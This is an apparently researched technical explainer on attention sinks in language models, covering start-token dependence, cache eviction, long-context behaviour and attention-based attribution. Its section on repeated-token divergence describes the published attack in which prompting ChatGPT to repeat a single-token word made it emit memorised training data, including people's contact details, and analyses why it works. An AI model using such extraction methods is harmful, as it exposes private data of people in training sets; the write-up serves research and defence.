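In two of their packing runs with models of about 120 million parameters, Barbero and colleagues began every training chunk with a start token and let all later tokens attend to it, even with intra-document masking. They tested the models on 100 texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, with and without the start token. For comparison, the first two rows of the table show a model trained without a fixed start token, for which the end-of-document marker served as the start token.

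| Training | Test input | Sink rate (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask, no fixed start token | Start token and text | 65.10 | 2.69 |
| Ordinary mask, no fixed start token | Text | 65.15 | 2.70 |
| Ordinary mask, fixed start token | Start token and text | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Ordinary mask, fixed start token | Text | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| Intra-document mask, fixed start token | Start token and text | 90.56 | 2.67 |
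| Intra-document mask, fixed start token | Text | 0.00 | 7.78 |

A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, and a loss of 7.56 to about 1,900. Both models with a fixed start token therefore predicted the text very poorly when that token was removed, even though it carries no information about the text.

The models probably differ because they learned to form the sink from different cues. With ordinary packing, the model has to detect the first position from the effects of the causal mask, which works for any text. With a fixed start token, the early layers can build the sink from that token's embedding alone, and they never have to handle an ordinary token in first position during training. If the start token is missing, nothing in the text triggers the sink, and heads that should add nothing instead add the value vectors of ordinary tokens.

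Barbero and colleagues did not trace the circuit in these models, so this explanation relies on what other studies found in larger ones. The missing token could also disrupt the models in ways unrelated to the sink. Giving each head an artificial key with a value vector of zero would help distinguish these explanations, because the loss should recover if the only problem is that the heads lack a harmless target for their attention.

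### Which released models depend on it

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of 18 released models with and without a start token. The table shows some of the results on Wikipedia text, mostly in passages of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | With start token | Without start token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
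| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 5.00 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.06 |

All six Gemma models in the study got worse without their start token, while none of the other twelve models worsened by more than 0.02. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing at random would give a perplexity of about 256,000. Gemma-7B did far worse than that, which means it confidently predicted wrong tokens.

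Without the start token, Gemma-7B and the two Gemma 2 models had no massive activations. The Gemma 3 models still had massive activations, but weaker ones, which may be why their performance dropped less. One would expect this pattern if Google always put the start token first when training the Gemma models, although the perplexities alone cannot confirm that it did.

The loss of massive activations does not fully explain the damage. When Owen and colleagues kept the start token but set the massive activations to zero where they first appeared, the perplexity of Gemma-2-9B rose only to 7.09 and that of Gemma-3-12B to 5.52. However, these activations grow gradually in both models, so later layers could have partly rebuilt them.

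Llama-2 does not need a start token because of how it was trained. According to Xiao and colleagues, its developers added start tokens before cutting the text into chunks, so the first token in each chunk was mostly random. Newer Llama models do not need a start token either. Peng and colleagues found that removing it from Llama-3.1-8B's input lowered the sink rate from 93.69% to 89.40%, but almost all of the drop was in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rate was 95.39% with the token and 95.35% without it.

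Removing the expected first token still slightly increases loss on short texts. In Llama-3.2-1B, Peng and colleagues measured a rise from 3.22 to 3.32 on texts of up to 64 tokens, whereas Owen and colleagues found a perplexity of 9.07 both with and without the token on much longer texts. If removal worsens only the first few predictions, averaging over a long text would hide the effect.

When the start token is missing, Mistral-7B's sink probably moves to a later token. The model's sink rate, which measures only the first position, fell from 87.45% to 1.87% without the start token, while its loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Owen and colleagues found that Mistral-7B still has massive activations without a start token, and that setting them to zero raises its perplexity from 5.00 to 1.8 million. The lower loss therefore doesn't show that a model can lose its sink without harm.

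### Missing and doubled start tokens in practice

The start token can come from the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, from the chat template, which arranges messages and markers, or from the library that runs the model. The input has no start token if each of these relies on another to add it, and has two if two of them add one.

Missing start tokens have distorted published evaluations. A user of a popular benchmarking program reported "terrible results" for Gemma-7B, though the same code worked for other models. smart-liu explained in *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness* that an outdated version of the program had omitted the start token, and that the results matched Google's after an update. The error also affected the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, a discussion opened by saishf, users pointed out that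 the model ranked lower than on another leaderboard and scored zero in mathematics. The maintainers traced the low scores to a missing start token, which was most likely the whole cause, and reran the tests.

These reports are informal, and the perplexities from Owen and colleagues are a better guide to the effect's size. Still, the reports show that someone comparing models could mistake a formatting error for a lack of ability. The benchmarking program's developers were still dealing with the problem in May 2024, when EleutherAI's *Pull requests* included a proposal to force the start token for Gemma models run through another library, vLLM.

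Omitting the start token can also affect fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained model further on their own data. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, a post by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, lists the missing token first among the errors it describes and compares the training loss with and without the token.

These errors have persisted in llama.cpp, a widely used library for running models on ordinary computers. *llama : require first token to be BOS* (ggerganov, 2023) made the start token compulsory and corrected the project's published perplexities. Three years later, *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) had to change the conversion code so that the newest Gemma models would receive their start token. The 2026 change includes no measurements, so it is evidence that the error still occurs but not of how much it harms Gemma 4.

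The llama.cpp library has also added too many start tokens. *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* corrected a mismatch between the model's settings and the chat template that could produce two start tokens. An example program put one before every message in a conversation until ggerganov fixed it in *simple-chat : fix BOS being added to each message* (2025).

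Doubling the start token does much less harm than omitting it from a Gemma model's input, at least in the models tested. Peng and colleagues found that a second start token raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.68 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.27 in Llama-3.2-1B, increasing perplexity by about 2% and 5%. With eight copies, the losses were 2.93 and 3.92. Start tokens between messages are a different case, because a start token can become an attention sink outside the first position and might draw attention away from the conversation.

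Open models differ in whether their inputs begin with a start token. Peng and colleagues name Qwen and Pythia as families whose inputs do not, while those of Llama and Mistral do. Even closely related models can differ. SmolLM2 has a Llama-type design, but viktoroo noted in *Is there no BOS token?* that its tokeniser adds no start token by default. In *bos_token is not added in tokenizing text by default*, khaimai found that Phi-3-medium omits the token that Phi-3-mini adds.

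A model can learn equally well with or without a start token. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with a start token and one without, and the models' scores differed by less than 0.2 percentage points on five of six benchmarks. Keeping the input format the same in training and in use matters more.

### Deleting the earliest tokens from memory

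A model can also begin with the correct first token and lose it later. As it generates text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama-2-7B, each of the 32 layers stores a key and a value for every token, and each of these contains 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, a token takes up about half a megabyte, and a text of 4,096 tokens about 2 gigabytes.

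Sliding-window attention limits memory use and computation by keeping only the most recent tokens. A model trained with such a window can adapt to it, but operators may also apply one to a model that could always attend to the first token during training. In that case, Xiao and colleagues found that perplexity jumps as soon as the text outgrows the cache and the first token is dropped.

*PeekKV* (2026) derives the exact effect of deleting one token from the cache. If a head gives token *j* the weight $a_j$, and its output is *o* before the deletion and *o′* after it, then

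$$o' - o = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a first token whose value vector is zero, and 0.05 to each of two other tokens, whose value vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The output has length 0.07. Deleting the first token raises the other weights to 0.5 each and the output length to 0.71, so a head that had almost no effect now makes a large update. Deleting one of the other tokens instead changes the output by only 0.05. A method that first deleted the tokens contributing least to the output would start with the first token, even though removing it changes the output about thirteen times as much as removing either of the others.

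Rebuilding the cache from the recent tokens at every step avoids the problem. The oldest token in the window then becomes the first token of a new input, so it can attend only to itself and presumably becomes a new sink. But the model must process the whole window again for every token it generates.

Xiao and colleagues' method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the cache along with the recent ones. It was up to 22.2 times faster than rebuilding the cache and produced nearly the same perplexity.

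In the book experiment, these four tokens reduced perplexity from 5,158 to 5.40, and four line breaks in their place worked almost as well. The model therefore needs only keys and values from tokens it processed at the start of the text, where the early layers mark them as sinks, and these tokens don't have to be the original opening words.

A plain window harms some models much more than others. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens from books while keeping different numbers of initial tokens in the cache, which held 4,096 tokens in total for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

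| Model | No initial tokens | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Only Llama-2-7B clearly benefited from more than one initial token. A model trained with a dedicated sink token may depend on it even more. In models with 160 million parameters, perplexity with a plain window was 27.87 after ordinary training and 1,235 after training with a dedicated sink token.

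### Stable output without memory of the text

With StreamingLLM, several model families kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens, although they could access only the tokens still in the cache. The method also numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so the model never has to handle a distance longer than the cache. For example, if the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, the next token gets position 7 instead of 9.

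The question-answering tests also measured stability. Xiao and colleagues joined the questions and answers of a science exam into one long stream, in which each question could be answered without the earlier ones. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.37% of the easier questions correctly with StreamingLLM, 91.29% when it received each question separately, and 0.12% with a plain window. In another test, the answer was always 20 lines before the question, and the models kept reasonable accuracy up to about 120,000 tokens because the relevant line was still in the cache.

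If a user gives a password on the first page of a text and asks for it fifty pages later, StreamingLLM will have kept the text's first few tokens but probably deleted the password. The stored values of later tokens, computed while the password was still available, may retain traces of it, but this isn't guaranteed. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) tested a sliding-window model on questions about facts scattered through long texts, and the model's accuracy fell to about 0.3, the level of random guessing.

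Perplexity is a poor measure of this kind of memory because a model can predict most words in a book well from nearby text alone. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged the StreamingLLM cache for Llama-2-7B from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, perplexity rose slightly, from 9.32 to 9.59.

Later methods choose which middle tokens to keep. *BellowsKV* (2026) describes two of them: H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and SnapKV scores each token by the attention it gets from the most recent queries. A sink usually survives under either method because it receives so much attention. These methods preserve more of the text than StreamingLLM, but eviction, as *Make Each Token Count* (2026) defines it, is permanent, so they cannot recover a token whose importance becomes clear only after it is deleted.

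### Texts longer than the training context

Keeping the whole cache does not make a model work beyond its training length. *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B, trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, scored 0 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests for long texts. The first token was available throughout, so its absence cannot be the cause. One method of changing how the model represents positions raised the score to 48.51, and another, YaRN, raised it to 9.74. This suggests that unfamiliar distances between tokens are a major part of the problem.

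The sink may still contribute, because a fixed score advantage gives the first token a smaller share of attention as the text grows. If all the other tokens have equal scores, the first token needs an advantage of 11.2 to keep 90% of the attention in a text of 8,000 tokens, and 14.0 in a text of 128,000. Methods such as YaRN also change the rotary angles that determine how well a query matches the first token's key.

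Models with a learned gate on each head's output can switch a head off without a sink, and they cope better with longer texts. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives these RULER scores, with YaRN applied at the two longest lengths:

| Text length (tokens) | Standard attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 64,000 | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | 31.7 | 58.8 |

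*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar advantage at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and suggests that attention sinks adapt poorly when YaRN changes the rotary angles without further training. This is plausible, but a gate changes more than the sink, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the sink. Models with and without the gate score almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so the sink does not seem to be a serious handicap at lengths seen in training.

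### Whether recent models still fail

Deleting the first token should do less damage in some newer designs. *ValueDiff* (2026) reports lower sink rates in recent models that normalise queries and keys, add gates, limit attention scores, or use learned sinks outside the text. In *Gated Sparse Attention*, standard attention gave nearly half of its weight to the first token, while the full gated and sparse design gave it less than 4%. By the formula in *PeekKV*, removing the first token doubles the remaining weights in a head that gave it 50% of its attention, but increases them by only about 4% in a head that gave it 4%.

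An average of 4% could still include a few heads that give the first token very high weights. If that token were deleted, a head that gave it 99% would have its remaining weights multiplied by a hundred. The lower averages therefore suggest a milder failure, but only a test that deletes the first token from these models could show that the failure is gone. Developers have little reason to risk deleting the initial tokens, since keeping four of them in Llama-2-7B takes about 2 megabytes of memory. Su and colleagues describe preserving sink tokens as a common approach in cache compression, and *BellowsKV*, published in October 2026, still exempts them from deletion.

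## Long repetitions of a single token

An attention sink can also fail while the first token is still in place. If a text repeats one word hundreds or thousands of times, some models start to treat the copies as first tokens too, and attention spreads over all of them. When asked to keep repeating a word, such models can start producing unrelated text, a failure researchers call repeated-token divergence.

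### Divergence in ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) described the failure in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They were testing whether outsiders could recover training data from ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. The model repeated a word several hundred times and then produced other text. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part copied training data word for word, including people's contact details. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and gave it 90 days to respond before publishing.

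They measured the effect in a related model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For single-token words, the probability of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1% soon after 250 copies. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand copies. Length alone therefore cannot explain the failure, because the multi-token words produced much longer texts without it.

Nasr and colleagues suspected that repetition has the same effect as the marker between packed documents, after which a model learns to ignore all earlier text. They found that the last-layer queries of repeated tokens in LLaMA-7B quickly became similar to the start token's query. They could not explain why only single-token words caused divergence.

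### Why copies resemble a first token

Yona and colleagues trace the problem to the early layers that normally mark the first token. In a model with rotary embeddings, copies of a token have the same value vector in the first layer, because position affects only queries and keys. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector whatever the attention weights, so an attention head produces the same output for a thousand copies as for one token attending to itself.

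A real prompt also contains a start token and some instructions, which slightly change the average. But this prefix has a fixed length, so its share of the average shrinks as the number of repetitions grows. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a prefix of 10 tokens receives half of the attention after 10 copies, 9% after 100 and 1% after 1,000.

Yona and colleagues prove a theorem about this process. Informally, as the number of copies grows, the hidden state of the last copy approaches the hidden state that the same token would have if it were the entire input. For one layer with *k* prefix tokens and *n* copies, the difference after the attention step is at most

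$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Here *r* is the length of the longest value vector, and δ limits how much more attention a head can give to some tokens than to others. Doubling the number of copies halves this limit. The result holds for any fixed number of layers, as long as position affects only queries and keys and its effect is bounded.

The published proof for deeper networks compares only the last token of each sequence, although deeper layers also use earlier copies of the token that may not have converged. The conclusion still holds because those early copies make up a shrinking share of the average as the sequence grows.

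The theorem does not determine how many copies a model needs before its output converges, and the number could be very large. If a head gives one prefix token a score 10 higher than each copy's, that token gets more attention than 22,000 copies combined. Heads with a smaller gap converge after far fewer copies. When Yona and colleagues repeated each of four words up to 500 times after a short prefix, the output of LLaMA-2's first attention layer came close to its output for that word alone.

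The neurons that normally enlarge the first token's hidden state then respond to the copies as well. The copies' hidden states grow with the number of repetitions until they are about as large as the start token's. In the middle layers, the copies attract about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. Yona and colleagues needed about 450 repetitions to produce these false sinks in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

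Switching these neurons off shrank the hidden states of both the start token and the copies, so the same neurons enlarge both. However, some words, such as "dust", did not produce false sinks in LLaMA-2 even after many repetitions, and the theorem does not explain why.

The averaging argument may explain why longer words are safer. If a word has two tokens, each attention output mixes two different value vectors, so it does not match the output of either token alone. This explanation fits the results for GPT-3.5, but outsiders cannot examine that model's hidden states to confirm it.

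### A sink rate of zero

Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate on 64 copies of a randomly chosen token, with no prefix. The rate was 0% in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but 62.28% in GPT2-XL. The sink rate can therefore be 0% without hundreds of repetitions.

They show that without added position vectors, the copies have identical hidden states throughout the network. The copies start with the same embedding, so they have the same value vectors and the same attention output. The feed-forward network then gives them all the same update, and the same holds in each later layer. Since the first token develops a massive activation, every other copy does too. A sink rate of zero therefore means that the first token no longer stands out from the other copies, although the model still produces sinks.

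In a model with no position information, each of *t* copies receives exactly 1/*t* of the attention. Rotary embeddings still make scores vary with distance, but no copy can receive a weight above

$$\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1}$$

where ξ is the largest score the head can give. With ξ = 2, the limit is 0.46 for 64 copies and 0.05 for 1,000. The proof therefore guarantees that the sink disappears only in long repetitions, while the measurements show that 64 copies were enough in these three models.

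In GPT-2, the learned position vectors make the copies of a repeated token differ, and the first copy still triggers the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first position's vector with the fifth's, the sink rate on the first token fell from 62.28% to 0.20%. When they swapped the two vectors, the sink moved to the fifth token, with a rate of 57.63% there and 1.44% on the first. They measured only attention, so these results do not show whether GPT2-XL can repeat a word reliably.

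*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports the same loss of the sink in five models with rotary embeddings. It also reports a test in which one of the first three tokens in a 64-token repetition was different from the rest. The table gives the sink rate on the first token.

| Model | All tokens identical (%) | Different token in 1st place (%) | In 2nd place (%) | In 3rd place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
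| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 41.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 7.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, copies of the repeated token had massive activations if they came before the different token, but not if they came after it. When the different token is in third place, two identical copies come before it and appear to share the attention. Two tokens with equal attention cannot each receive more than half of a head's total, which would explain why, at a stricter threshold of 0.5, the sink rate was 67% with the different token in second place but 2% with it in third.

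One different token still made a clear difference in repetitions of 256 tokens. This is compatible with the theorem, since Yona and colleagues needed at least 450 repetitions to produce false sinks after a prefix.

Pythia-1B has a sink rate of 73% on ordinary text without a start token, but a different token barely restored its sink in repeated text. Identical value vectors therefore do not fully explain the loss of the sink in every model.

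### A targeted correction

Yona and colleagues designed a correction that prevents false sinks without removing the real one. In LLaMA-2, it records the value of one sink neuron at the second token, where the neuron is normally inactive. It then sets the neuron to that value at every later position, including those of generated tokens. The first token keeps its massive activation, but this neuron can no longer produce one at later tokens.

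The correction assumes that the second token is not already a false sink. If an input has no start token and begins with two copies of the same word, the neuron should be just as active at the second token as at the first. Copying the neuron's value at the second token to later positions would then spread the fault.

To check for side effects, Yona and colleagues ran five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness before and after the change. The table shows the score differences in percentage points.

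| Test | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for LLaMA-2. But Mistral's score fell on all five tests, which suggests that the correction slightly reduces its performance. This may be because the correction also affects full stops and line breaks, which can have massive activations in ordinary text.

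The evidence that the correction stops divergence is much weaker. Yona and colleagues give two examples from LLaMA-1, but no success rate across many words and models. Filtering out repeated words would not be enough either, because some inputs without exact repetition can cause the same fault.

### Whether newer models still diverge

It is unclear whether the leading models of 2025 and 2026 still diverge. Even in 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, their attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other production model they had tested. Among open models, false sinks form in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the first token loses its advantage on repeated text in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-7B. But all three models date from 2024, and researchers measured their attention and hidden states, not how often they abandon a request to repeat a word. Outsiders cannot check closed models for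 false sinks because the attention weights are not public.

The sink does not explain every problem with repeated words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined the errors that five Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models made when counting short lists of repeated words. Attention was spread about as widely over the list when the models failed as when they succeeded. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the entropy of attention, a measure of this spread, was 2.17 in the failing condition and 2.13 in the successful one. The start token also still received the most attention in every layer, so false sinks cannot explain these errors.

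Repetition can also affect tasks that do not require the model to repeat anything. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studies how repeated text in a prompt changes a model's ability to retrieve information, and whether the effect depends on where the answer has to go. It discusses Yona and colleagues' findings as related work but does not claim that the same mechanism is responsible.

### From false sinks to unrelated text

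Researchers have not established how false sinks cause a model to stop performing its task. The copies may draw attention away from the instructions. Suppose that a head gives an important instruction token a score of 8, the real sink a score of 5 and each of 1,000 ordinary copies a score of 0. After the softmax, the instruction token receives 72% of the attention. If all the copies become sinks with a score of 5, its share drops to 2%.

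The theorem also suggests an explanation that does not depend on sinks. As the last copy's hidden state approaches that of a single token, the model's prediction approaches the one it would make if the text had just begun with that word. Almost anything could follow, and the request to repeat the word would no longer matter. This resembles the "reset" that Nasr and colleagues proposed. In the two published examples, the correction made LLaMA-1 continue repeating the word. This suggests that false sinks contribute to divergence, but two examples are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

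The link to leaked training data is even less certain. Yona and colleagues say they do not know how attention sinks would cause a leak. In their example, 50 repetitions led Pythia-12B to paraphrase a web page from its training data. Nasr and colleagues counted only word-for-word copies of at least 50 tokens, so they would not have counted this paraphrase. Fifty repetitions are also far fewer than the other models needed to form false sinks, so Pythia-12B may have diverged for a different reason.

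Divergence and leakage may have partly separate causes. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, LLaMA-7B diverged without producing training data. They suggest that GPT-3.5 leaked so much because its developers may have trained it on the same text many times, which increases memorisation. On this view, repetition causes divergence, and the model's earlier training determines how much of the text that follows is memorised. The most effective repeated words produced over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective. Some words caused divergence less often, and some led to less memorised text even when the model diverged.

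## Ranking, retrieval and other tasks where early text gains influence

The first token usually has little influence on a head's output, despite the attention it receives. Other text near the start of an input can affect the output more than its attention weights suggest, because later tokens pass its content on. This difference between attention and influence matters in tasks such as ranking search results or comparing two answers, where the order of the candidates should not affect the result. The attention sink does not necessarily explain a model's preference for the first candidate, because the sink is at the first token of the whole prompt, usually well before the first candidate, and may even reduce the influence of early text.

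### Measuring what a token contributes

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of each token's weighted value vector instead of its attention weight alone. This accounts for short value vectors but ignores the vectors' direction, so it cannot show whether a token adds to a head's output or cancels part of it.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction as well. If $o_i$ is the output for token *i*, and $\tilde v_j$ is token *j*'s value vector after the head's final transformation, then token *j* contributes

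$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\;a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}=a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Contributions sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. Suppose that value vectors are single numbers, −0.02 for the first token and 1 for the second, and that a head gives these tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The output is −0.018 + 0.1 = 0.082, so the first token's contribution is −0.018/0.082 = −0.22 and the second's is 0.1/0.082 = 1.22. The first token gets 90% of the attention but only reduces the output from 0.1 to 0.082.

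The negative value in this example is realistic. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five models, the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head and pointed slightly away from them, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2.

Cunningham and Cirone then tested how well each factor predicts contributions in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of the variation that each explains.

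| Predictor | First token (%) | Later tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Direction | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| Length and direction | 72.5 | 2.1 |
| Attention weight and direction | 61.1 | 83.4 |

Attention weight is a moderately good guide to the contributions of later tokens, but a very poor one for the first token.

A small contribution can still matter. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero. This is a cleaner test than deleting the token because it leaves the attention weights unchanged. They conclude that the sink suppresses information by opposing a direction that the other value vectors share. However, Gu and colleagues' small models, whose sink had a value vector of zero, did as well as ordinary ones. Llama may therefore rely on the opposing vector only because it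 learned to, and another model could do without it.

### Attention maps as explanations

People often use attention maps to explain a model's answer, treating the most attended words as the reasons for it. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* used a fine-tuned Llama 3 model to rate patients' health before surgery. To estimate how much each phrase in the input contributed to the rating, the researchers averaged the last layer's attention over all heads and ranked the phrases by the attention they received. Unless such an analysis excludes the first token, that token is likely to rank near the top for every patient. A similar map of a contract could highlight the start token more strongly than the clause that decided the answer.

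*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses attention to trace clinical summaries to their sources. For each token in the summary, the method adds up the attention to each source sentence, picks the sentence with the highest total, and uses that total to measure how well the source supports the token. An uncorrected sink could distort this in two ways. If the first token is part of a source sentence, that sentence could get the highest total regardless of its content. If the first token is outside the source, idle heads attend to it and lower every sentence's total, so a total could be low even when the source supports the token well.

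The simplest correction is to exclude the sink. *Investigating cross-lingual training for offensive language detection* removed BERT's special markers from its attention maps because they might overshadow the other tokens. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends keeping only content tokens when analysing the translation model NLLB-200, whose sinks are language tags and punctuation. In a decoder-only model without a start token, the sink can be an ordinary word, so the filter has to use position instead of token type.

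Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 creates a new problem because it hides when a head is nearly idle. Suppose that a head is nearly idle for one patient, giving the first token 0.9 of its attention, but gives it only 0.6 for another, and that "heart failure" gets half of the rest each time. The phrase's original weights are 0.05 and 0.2, but after rescaling both are 0.5. If the value vectors are similar, the phrase actually added four times as much to the head's output for the second patient as for the first.

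Blocking attention to the most attended tokens can have little effect on BERT's accuracy. *Multilingual multi-aspect explainability analyses on machine reading comprehension models* reports the effect of blocking parts of the attention map while training BERT to answer questions about a passage. Without blocking, 80.7% of the answers exactly matched a reference answer. The score was 80.8% with attention to the marker at the start of the input blocked, and 79.0% with attention to all three special markers blocked. It fell to 12.8% when the passage could not attend to the question. BERT has no causal mask, and the models could adapt to the blocking during training, so an already trained decoder-only model might react differently.

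Attention weights are also unreliable for ordinary tokens. Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by several measures and set the value vectors of the highest-ranked ones to zero. In all four models they tested, removing the tokens with the largest contributions damaged predictions more than removing those with the most attention. They excluded sink tokens, so the sink cannot explain the difference.

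In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) masked random parts of a model's context and measured how the probability of its answer changed. Attention averaged over all heads predicted these changes poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. For example, when the model answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

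Their own method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of a part *s* of the input is

$$w_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to *s*, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's learned coefficient. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that mask the input many times for each new answer. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model, from 32 maskings of each of 2,000 examples, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run. In the tests on supplied documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored only parts of those documents. The improvement therefore reflects differences between heads and does not measure the error caused by the sink.

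Measuring influence by masking would exaggerate what the first token contributes, for the same reason that deleting the token from memory does. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector understates the contribution. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) uses this product to decide which tokens to keep in memory, and warns that sink tokens score so low that the method could delete them by mistake.

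### How early text gains influence

Consider an input of three tokens and a model with two layers, in which every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. To keep the example simple, each layer replaces a token's content with the average of what it attends to, with no residual stream or feed-forward network. After the first layer, token 2 contains equal parts of tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 contains a third of each token. In the second layer, token 3 averages these mixtures:

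$$\tfrac13(1,0,0)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)=\left(\tfrac{11}{18},\tfrac{5}{18},\tfrac{2}{18}\right)$$

When attention is perfectly even, with no sink, token 3 gives token 1 a third of its attention in each of the two layers, yet draws 61% of its final content from token 1. Content from token 1 can reach token 3 by three routes: directly in the first layer, directly in the second, or through token 2. Content from token 2 has two routes, and token 3's own content has one.

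Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, generalise this example. They treat the mask as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that can attend to it, and add up all the routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

$$P^{(t)}=A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(0)}$$

The entry $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the share of token *i*'s content that comes from input token *j*. Under a causal mask without position encodings, the share from the first token approaches 1 as layers are added. For every other token *j*, there are constants *C* and ε between 0 and 1 such that

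$$P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t$$

The bound shrinks faster for later tokens. The proof depends on softmax never making an attention weight exactly zero. A sliding window slows convergence on the first token but does not prevent it. If all tokens can attend to a fixed prefix, the content converges on the whole prefix instead.

Wu and colleagues also present the theorem as an explanation of attention sinks, because sinks tend to form at the tokens on which the content converges. The link is weaker than it looks, because the theorem describes content that accumulates over many layers, whereas a sink is a high attention weight within one layer. In the three-token example, content accumulates without a sink. The matrix product also counts all attention to a sink as content drawn from it, even if the sink's value vector is close to zero.

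Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the pull towards the start. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score, equal to the distance between the tokens times a constant *m*. For a token *x* positions back, the share of content is then roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor is the number of routes, which grows with distance, and the second reflects the penalty. Their product is largest at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With *m* = 0.8, the value Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, the most influential token is about 8 positions back in a network of 11 layers and about 24 back in one of 31. They derive a similar but weaker bias towards recent tokens for rotary embeddings, assuming that models mainly use the parts of the query and key that rotate slowly. In both cases, adding layers moves the peak towards the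 start of the sequence.

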